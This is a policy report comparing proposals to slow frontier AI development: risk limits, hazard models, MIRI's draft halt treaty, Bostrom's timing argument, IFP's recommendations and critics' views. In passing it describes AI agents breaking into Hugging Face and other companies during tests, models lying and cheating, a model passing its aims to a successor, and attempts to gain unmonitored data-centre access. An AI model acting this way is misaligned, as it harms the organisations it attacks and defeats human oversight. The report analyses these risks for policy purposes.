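The assessors have to judge risks in advance because a regulator cannot wait to learn from the first catastrophe. During a fast takeoff, they would also have to judge how a company would handle models it has not built yet. AI Futures Project would want to see plans for how the company would respond if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if a model tried to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Assessors would also need reasons to believe that managers would follow those plans.

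Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. If they wait until a billion people are dead, they may have lost the power to intervene long before then. AI Futures Project prefers earlier signs, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, but thinks these are still vague and might be harder to agree on.

### Where 1% a month comes from

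AI Futures Project derives its figure from an example with three frontier companies. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If every company runs the same risk *r* each month, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *r*)^54. For a total risk of 40%, this chance must equal 0.6, so *r* is 1 − 0.6^(1/54), or about 0.94%. AI Futures Project rounds this to 1%. It expects the early months to be safer than the later months, so the highest risk allowed in any one month would be above the average.

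Every input is a guess or an assumption. AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers only as an example. The next table applies the same formula to other inputs.

| Total risk accepted | Companies | Months | Average risk per company per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 18 | 0.94% |
| 40% | 3 | 30 | 0.57% |
| 40% | 5 | 18 | 0.57% |
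| 20% | 3 | 18 | 0.41% |

The weakest assumption in the example is that the takeoff lasts 18 months. That is its length at full speed, but a company that has to stay below a risk limit will probably take longer. If the limit lengthened the takeoff to 30 months and each company used its full 1% every month, the total risk would be about 60%, well above the intended 40%. A monthly limit therefore has to be combined with a limit on total risk or become stricter over time.

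The target also allows far more risk than other industries accept. AI Futures Project compares it with the rule for aircraft, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One per cent a month is about 14,000 times that risk per hour, and the event would be far worse. AI Futures Project concedes that the target is enormously high, but thinks companies might struggle to meet even that. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

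### Arguments for and against a risk limit

Under a risk limit, a company gains nothing by slowing down unless that makes it safer. It can also meet the limit in ways that other rules don't reward. Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has been trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. A compute floor would let the company keep using the model for whatever research its remaining chips allowed. Under a risk limit, the assessors would raise their estimate of the risk, and the company would have to withdraw the model or find a convincing way to contain it.

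The company would also have a reason to choose safer methods that cost more. AI Futures Project gives the examples of algorithms that are ten times less efficient, models that reason only in ways people can read, and AI systems that constantly monitor other AIs. The company would want to name someone in advance with the authority to shut down a model. A company with a strong safety case could go faster, which would give everyone more time to use capable models for safety research.

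All of this depends on estimates that nobody knows how to make well. METR already examines companies from the inside, but the reviews AI Futures Project cites do not give a numerical estimate of the risk. No one can check an estimate of 1% against experience either, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the true risk is 0.1% or 3% a month. Even at 3% a month, a single company would have about a 69% chance of getting through the year without one. Averaging several assessors' estimates reduces the effect of any one outlier, but it does not help if they all make the same mistake.

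Companies would also put pressure on the assessors, because lowering an estimate from 1.1% to 0.9% might decide whether an expensive training run goes ahead. A government that disliked a particular company could also apply pressure. AI Futures Project worries that a bad version of the scheme could displace cruder rules that are harder to game.

A monthly risk limit also encourages companies to focus on the next few months. A project that might solve alignment in three years doesn't lower this month's risk estimate, so a company may prefer to spend its safety budget on monitoring. The estimate also doesn't easily account for what happens when a rival steals or distils a model. AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems. Requiring a minimum amount of safety research alongside the risk limit would at least protect some of the long-term work.

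### When a risk limit conflicts with a deadline

AI Futures Project wants the limit to keep risk down without letting China overtake the United States. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Because of that estimate, Gan sets a deadline in his paper on risk ceilings, so that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. He asks whether a regulator can promise both the ceiling and the deadline when nobody knows how effective safety research is.

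He describes the danger by a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12 and gives an 11% chance of catastrophe, which is 1 − *e*^(−0.12). In his model, the hazard comes from two sources, and safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

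*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. A pause temporarily removes the danger of moving to the next model, but the current model keeps running.

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6% each. A plan that includes a pause must keep the hazard below the ceiling before the pause, during it and after development resumes. At full speed the hazard passes the ceiling in the fourteenth month, so a pause must begin by then. During the pause, the hazard from running the current model must also be below the ceiling. At the start of the takeoff it is well below, at about 0.002 a month.

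Staying below the ceiling afterwards is much harder. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start that moves all the chips used for capability research to safety research. By his equations, the hazard still climbs to about 0.13 a month as the takeoff ends, more than twice the ceiling. A regulator enforcing the monthly ceiling would therefore have to reject this pause, even though it lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

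Gan also partly disagrees with AI Futures Project's preference for extra time late in a takeoff. In his standard scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, because what researchers learn then helps make every later model safer. Starting around the ninth month is better only if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start. His case for an early pause is much weaker if early research yields little knowledge about later models.

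It can also be impossible to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times. Gan calculates that each halving would take 2.9 months with every chip devoted to safety research, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

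If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short under any plan. In his standard case, a month of safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A regulator would need to be confident that it removes at least 4.8% to promise both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured this effect, and Gan worked back to the 8.3% from AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

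He does find a plan that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The company first puts all its compute into safety research for a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development schedule a year late with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe.

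But customers would get no service for two and a half years. Gan estimates they would lose only 13% of the value of five years' service, because he expects the company to have so many more chips in the later years. A hospital or business that relied on the models would probably consider its loss much larger. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, seven and a half months of learning are enough, and customers would lose about 4% of the five-year value under a milder version of the plan.

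If safety research turns out less productive than the regulator hoped, the policy can't deliver both the promised safety and the promised pace. A risk ceiling slows development until the risk is low enough, which may give China time to catch up. With fixed shares of compute, new models arrive on schedule but are more dangerous than the regulator had planned for.

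## When does the argument lead to an international halt?

Some people expect safety research to progress too slowly to make advanced AI safe in time, no matter how companies or governments allocate chips. They want every country to stop building more capable AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty for an international halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on each article.

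### Four premises

The argument for a halt runs roughly like this:

1. AI far more capable than people would probably escape their control.
2. Researchers will not solve alignment in the time available.
3. Nobody can predict dangerous capabilities well enough to stop just short of them.
4. Partial limits, such as a cap on training compute, wear away as algorithms improve.

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a model, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave in a new situation. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when a failure would be irreversible. Anyone who finds loss of control far-fetched will reject the argument's first premise.

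Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects the second premise, since he expects a lot from one or two extra years of research. Others expect AI to do much of the alignment research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them is the step that may go wrong.

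OpenAI's capability thresholds and IFP's thresholds for automated research rely on the assumption, contrary to the third premise, that someone will recognise a dangerous level in time. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI did not know which abilities would appear at which perplexity score, which is evidence against this assumption. AI Futures Project accepts that better algorithms weaken its compute floors, but expects a government that measures capabilities to tighten them fast enough.

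Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they don't ask readers to be certain of any of this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI ever outperforms people at every task. But if the risk is only 10%, the case for a halt depends heavily on what would be lost by delaying.

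The halt has to be worldwide because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

### The 2025 statement

A month before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the early signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

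Dean Ball objected that the drafters had not explained how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. Scott Alexander defended such statements as a way to motivate people to work out the details. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty to show what the prohibition could look like in practice.

Someone who signed the statement could still reject the treaty, because they might be happy for companies to keep improving their models until the models come close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think nobody would know when models were that close, so they would stop advancing general-purpose AI at roughly its 2025 level.

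### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their draft best guesses, to be revised in negotiation.

| What the draft covers | Figure |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of a model built before the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Anything above 10^22 FLOP and below those bans |
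| Chips that may stay outside monitored sites | Groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Time to find, list and gather all larger groups | 120 days |
| Updates to the list | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before anyone moves chips | 14 days |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 inspections a year in any one country |
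| Notice before a country withdraws | 12 months |

The ban on new training would start at a lower level of compute than some developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using all of these models. To train a new model in the monitored range, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to agree in writing. A technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

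The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist could run small experiments but not build a banned model in a reasonable time. Governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

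Inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that nobody was training a banned model. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would help prevent training. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft treaty concentrates on preventing new training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. That assessment is now out of date, since METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. If governments signed the treaty now, models like Anthropic's would remain in use, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was using them for banned research. Scher and colleagues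 warned that checking this might become impossible if governments waited too long.

### Why research is included

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, training a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22. Someone with 16 chips could then train, in a week and without telling anyone, a model as capable as today's models at the treaty's upper limit. To prevent this by controlling hardware alone, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

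Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need few or no specialised chips.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Researchers could continue to develop AI for specific uses such as drug discovery, as long as this did not advance general abilities. Officials would face the same borderline cases as auditors of a research-model lag, but under the draft, a scientist whose work was judged to be banned could face severe penalties.

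Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Monitoring that many people is manageable. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of researchers pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

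Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they propose it reluctantly.

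### Whether anyone could enforce it

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own suspected sites. Each would have to rely on the permanent inspectors at declared data centres, on its own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty promises asylum.

If a country broke the rules, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain its aims publicly, stop once the threat had gone, and take no territory. It would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards.

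The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, some signatories might cheat with secret programmes, or accusations of cheating might lead to war. Scher and colleagues reply that a credible threat of force makes cheating less attractive, and point to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They also admit that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be less credible, because attacking a superpower would be far more dangerous than attacking Iran or North Korea.

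Carlsmith thinks countries may have less reason to cheat than people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. He imagines a different game where the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have good reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it holds back, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50% and gains you only a better position if humanity survives.

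Suppose extinction is worth nothing, and a world in which neither side rushed is worth the average of one you lead and one your rival leads. With Carlsmith's percentages, you should hold back as long as a world your rival leads is worth at least a ninth of one you lead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each hunter will join in only if he expects the others to. Mutual trust could therefore sustain a halt, at least between leaders who believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who doesn't believe in it will race anyway.

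### How the halt would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift its restrictions once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving problems and broadly agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They might add further conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Any amendment needs consensus, so either the United States or China alone could keep the restrictions in place.

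Bostrom fears that a prohibition would become permanent, because a strictly enforced one leaves no country where development can continue. He also fears a sudden jump from accumulated progress when the limits end. The treaty guards against a jump better than a simple pause on training would, since it restricts research into chips and algorithms and lets the council cap chip production. It protects much less against a permanent ban, because it is designed to outlast political pressure, which will also make it hard to end even when it should end.

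*AI 2040: Plan A* would slow development by international agreement without stopping it permanently. Companies could build better models during the slowdown, so researchers would have more capable systems to study and the public would get some of the benefits sooner. Capabilities would also jump less when the slowdown ended. But the slowdown is safe only if alignment research can keep up with the slower pace and someone notices in time if it falls behind. Scher and colleagues reject both assumptions.

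### Who would hold the power

The treaty would gather AI chips into monitored sites, track scientists and give two governments a veto over what anyone may train. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is strong against an unregulated race but weaker against embedded evaluators or compute floors, which are also meant to restrain the companies and would need far less surveillance.

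Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power and about giving ground to authoritarian states. He thinks an agreement should probably allow safety research and, eventually, development, but he expects this to concentrate power further. A complete shutdown avoids some of that concentration, but may also stop the alignment research it is meant to allow time for.

He still supports what he calls "building the brakes", because if survival requires a slowdown, humanity would die without a way to slow down. He thinks even a brief or partial slowdown could help. He accepts that the available options for restraint may sometimes do more harm than good, even while a significant risk of losing control remains. He also disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research to work almost entirely on restraint.

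### The lives that delay costs

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secret information during inspections, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. Bostrom measures the harm of forgoing useful AI in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

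In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built and doesn't kill everyone, they have an average of 1,400, because everyone then has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below 97%. But the model compares building superintelligence now only with never building it, and the more useful question is how long to wait.

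Waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety research saves more lives than other causes of death take that year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people in the model die from other causes. If the risk is 10%, waiting a year lowers it by only one point, so more people die during the wait than the research saves. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to several cases.

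| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk is now 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | 26 years |
| 10% | None | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A decades-long halt is best only if the danger is very high and research reduces it slowly. On these figures, a 10% risk never justifies a halt that long.

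However, the formula overstates the harm of short delays. It uses the same death rate every year, and a rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 years of life left. But 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8% of eight billion people a year, because most people alive today will die much later. At that rate, a 10% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year would justify waiting about four years instead of none. Bostrom acknowledges that the best delay could be much longer if ordinary medicine became able to slow ageing, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

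Bostrom also leaves out future generations. In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover the view that prioritizes preventing extinction but set it aside for length. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues after the people now alive would wait longer than the table suggests. Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

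In his more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until AI matches people at most intellectual work, then pause for a few months or years before putting it into wide use. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once it exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another, and the people studying it may not be able to contain it.

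## What do those who doubt the case for slowing propose?

Many people who doubt that AI development should slow still have plans for dealing with its risks. The Institute for Progress would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society over decades and would rather strengthen its defences than restrict developers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants development to go as fast as possible. Other critics fear that a slowdown would delay cures, protect the leading companies or hurt open-weight models.

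### Preparing for a danger that may not come

In an August 2026 IFP report, Fist and colleagues examine three claims they find in *Pacing the Frontier*: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace is a good response. They find the most evidence for the first. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, for example, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with about as much time achieved 23%. For the other two claims, they find mainly qualitative arguments, which they cannot rule out. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, especially since governments may regulate badly.

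They therefore look for low-regret measures, which are worth their cost even if the feared risk never materialises. By their five criteria, a measure should:

1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
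4. avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

### What a threshold might look like

Under IFP's if-then version of pacing, nobody limits research until it crosses a threshold. IFP gives some illustrations, though it does not propose any of them:

- Models improve faster than a set rate on benchmarks that they have not yet mastered.
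- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- Someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with commercially available equipment, for less than a set sum.
- Misaligned models cause more than a set amount of harm over a given period.

Crossing a threshold would lead officials and companies to consider moving compute and staff away from the most dangerous research, but it would not automatically restrict anything. Engineers who had been automating AI research might instead build scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or use AI to repair insecure software. IFP has not settled how the government would persuade companies to do this. It suggests a government agency could subsidise compute for their alignment teams, and wants any plan to keep the companies commercially viable.

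Most of these thresholds would give little warning. By the time a model can break encryption, the dangerous skill already exists, and a threshold for misalignment would be crossed only after harm has occurred. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have crossed it depends on where officials had set the level. A limit on the rate of improvement would take effect earlier, but it could also interrupt rapid but harmless progress.

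### The 23 recommendations

IFP's recommendations cover seven areas, beginning with transparency. IFP asks companies to publish how much compute they spend on AI-designed experiments, how often people review the AI's work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It would keep these disclosures voluntary but have Congress require companies to provide information about risks and incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and would have to say whether it involved internal use. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Voluntary publication may not reveal much, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

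IFP would build up the government's expertise by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year and about 184 staff. Some of the staff would work inside the companies, and CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

CAISI would write risk-management guidelines with the companies, covering thresholds, human oversight and how much compute should go to safety. IFP mainly wants officials and companies to work out in advance what they would do the day after capabilities jumped, and does not expect anyone to follow the guidelines exactly.

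Verification needs the most technical work, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are doing it. IFP proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run models but not train them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP acknowledges that a real government would have far better spies and hackers than any contestant. But it fears that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because inspectors who can't tell safe work from dangerous work may have to shut down whole data centres.

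IFP also wants to make society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. In a three-year program called Operation Patchlight, AI would find and repair security flaws in open-source software before attackers could use them. IFP also proposes spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in travellers, hospitals and waste water. Better defences would raise the level of AI capability at which pacing became necessary.

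Another group of measures would extend the American lead over China, so that American companies would have time to be more careful. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, and rent more through cloud services abroad. IFP would close these routes. If the government also acted against distillation and theft, IFP thinks the lead could grow from about eight months to more than two years in the best case.

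A reader of Fist and Khan's essay asked how anyone can extend the lead without speeding up the research that pacing is meant to slow. Chip controls and better security mostly avoid this conflict because they hold rivals back, but IFP's support for more American data centres and electricity does not. IFP itself says the leading companies use more compute to develop new models than to serve paying customers, so much of the new capacity would speed up research unless the companies changed how they divide their compute.

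Finally, IFP would use the government's AI dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and discuss which verification methods each side would accept. American and Chinese companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### One measure that passes and one that fails

The next table applies IFP's criteria to the reporting of incidents and to a ban on new data centres, which IFP opposes.

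| Criterion | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Ban new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous development | Yes: companies report only critical safety incidents | No: a ban affects every use of AI |
| Lets existing AI spread | Yes: customers keep their service | No: customers get less computing power |
| Worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless | Yes: reports would still reveal security failures | No: the country would lose the growth and research that the chips could have supported |
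| Fair to the cautious | Mostly: a company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them | No: a country with a ban falls behind countries without one |
| Hard to misuse | Mostly: a duty to report gives officials no power to stop a project | Unclear: officials could favour some companies with exemptions |

Most limits that pacing advocates want would fail at least one criterion if governments imposed them today. A research-model lag, for example, would hamper engineers even if automated research never became dangerous. IFP would therefore wait for a threshold.

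The best argument against waiting is that preparation may take too long. IFP says AI's hacking capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would grow about 28-fold if Congress and CAISI took two years to agree on thresholds. Supporters of IFP's approach can answer that a limit based on poor measurements may stop the wrong research, and that better measurement is useful to both sides.

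*Radical Optionality* also argues for preparing under uncertainty. It assumes, among other things, that there is a real possibility of AI causing change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that the risks and benefits are highly uncertain, and that some government oversight is needed. Someone can accept these assumptions without thinking that recursive self-improvement is likely.

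IFP's reasoning implies that it should move towards supporting limits if outsiders find that AI is speeding up research at several companies while safeguards fall behind. METR's October assessment provides some of that evidence, but only for Anthropic. If companies automated nearly all their research and capabilities still grew at today's rate, there would be much less reason to limit that research.

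### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with IFP more about what to expect from AI than about what to do now. Their April 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes what they consider the median outcome. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI will transform intellectual work as earlier machines transformed physical work, but over decades rather than months or years.

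They expect this to take so long because a new capability is only the first step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent language models, and companies turn them into products such as an AI code editor. Some people start writing simple apps with the editor, and eventually people change how they work and what they expect from software. A model's good test scores don't show that a product based on it is useful. To adopt one, a hospital would also have to retrain staff, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators.

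Automated research speeds up invention much more than the later stages. The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that many barriers to adoption are likely to remain even with much better models. On this view, a company could double its rate of progress without doubling the rate at which AI changes the economy.

### When a restriction is extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts the economic half of this argument but thinks AI's dangers are not normal. Because models can acquire harmful abilities that their own developers did not expect, he believes governments may have to stop companies from releasing them. Two weeks later, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that such extraordinary measures need an unusually strong justification.

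They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, such as by emergency order. Stopping a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do at least the first two.

This reply, which Kapoor and Narayanan published two months before *Pacing the Frontier*, deals mainly with misuse. Their test gives a different result for loss of control. When a company's own agents break into another company, the developer is much more directly responsible than it is when a criminal uses its product. If Congress passed a research-model lag to prevent such accidents, the law would be precautionary, but it would restrict the people creating the risk and go through normal lawmaking. The same lag would be much harder to defend if the president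 imposed it by emergency order.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no comparable bottleneck because its basic methods are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. Supporters of a halt would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck, though one that weakens as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

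Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience because a restriction on release fails as soon as one developer anywhere publishes a similar model, while repaired software protects its users no matter who has the model. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. It requires ordinary policymaking across much of society, and officials find it easier to justify restricting a few AI companies.

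They don't object to every restriction. They call American export controls on chips modest, and they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also don't oppose rules on how people use AI. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains that the 2025 paper criticised overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The reviewer thinks the paper's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

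### What slow adoption does not settle

An AI company adopts its own models much faster than a hospital adopts AI, because its engineers already know how to use the models and usually get them first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not have to. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against expecting sudden mass unemployment, but a weak one against fears about loss of control.

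The danger may also arrive before defenders can build resilience. IFP explains that what largely holds back someone who wants to make a biological weapon is a lack of information, which AI can supply. Defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment to clean the air in buildings. A few extra months before a dangerous model appears could help them a great deal, so people who mainly want resilience may also have a reason to support pacing.

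*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their paper is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. They wrote the paper so that events could count against it, and a later text is more specific. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and co-authors from both sides of the debate expect the best models to score close to the maximum on existing benchmarks by 2028. They also expect that, until at least the end of 2029, AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability.

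Higher benchmark scores alone should not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. They would have much more reason to reconsider if, by 2028, hospitals and airlines safely let AI do critical work with little supervision. People who expected an early takeoff should reconsider if AI still makes elementary mistakes in ordinary offices in 2030.

### Huang's case for speed

Six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reported that Huang wanted companies to push ahead despite the warnings. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*, he said the United States should develop AI "irrespective of anybody else" because the country's prosperity depends on it. He also said companies should never ship products that are unsafe or not ready.

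He doesn't want a law to enforce this. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* reports that he thinks market forces are enough. In his view, a company that doubts its product's safety should not release it, and a company that feels its development is getting out of control should pause, fix the problem and continue. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg similarly argues that any company that neglects alignment will fall behind.

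Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees Huang's position hardening because in September he put the risk that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero. That is compatible with his August statement, since a company can lose control of a model without ending the world. But zero is hard to defend for an event that nobody can rule out. Nvidia also profits directly from demand for AI chips, as Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* notes, which is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully, though his argument about markets could still be right.

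*Radical Optionality* grants that the argument that competition rewards safety has some merit. Customers will leave a company whose products embarrass or harm them. But they can't judge a model they have never used, and the people it harms may not be customers. A rule against releasing unsafe products also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Google's Gemini also got into three companies' systems during a test, although Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

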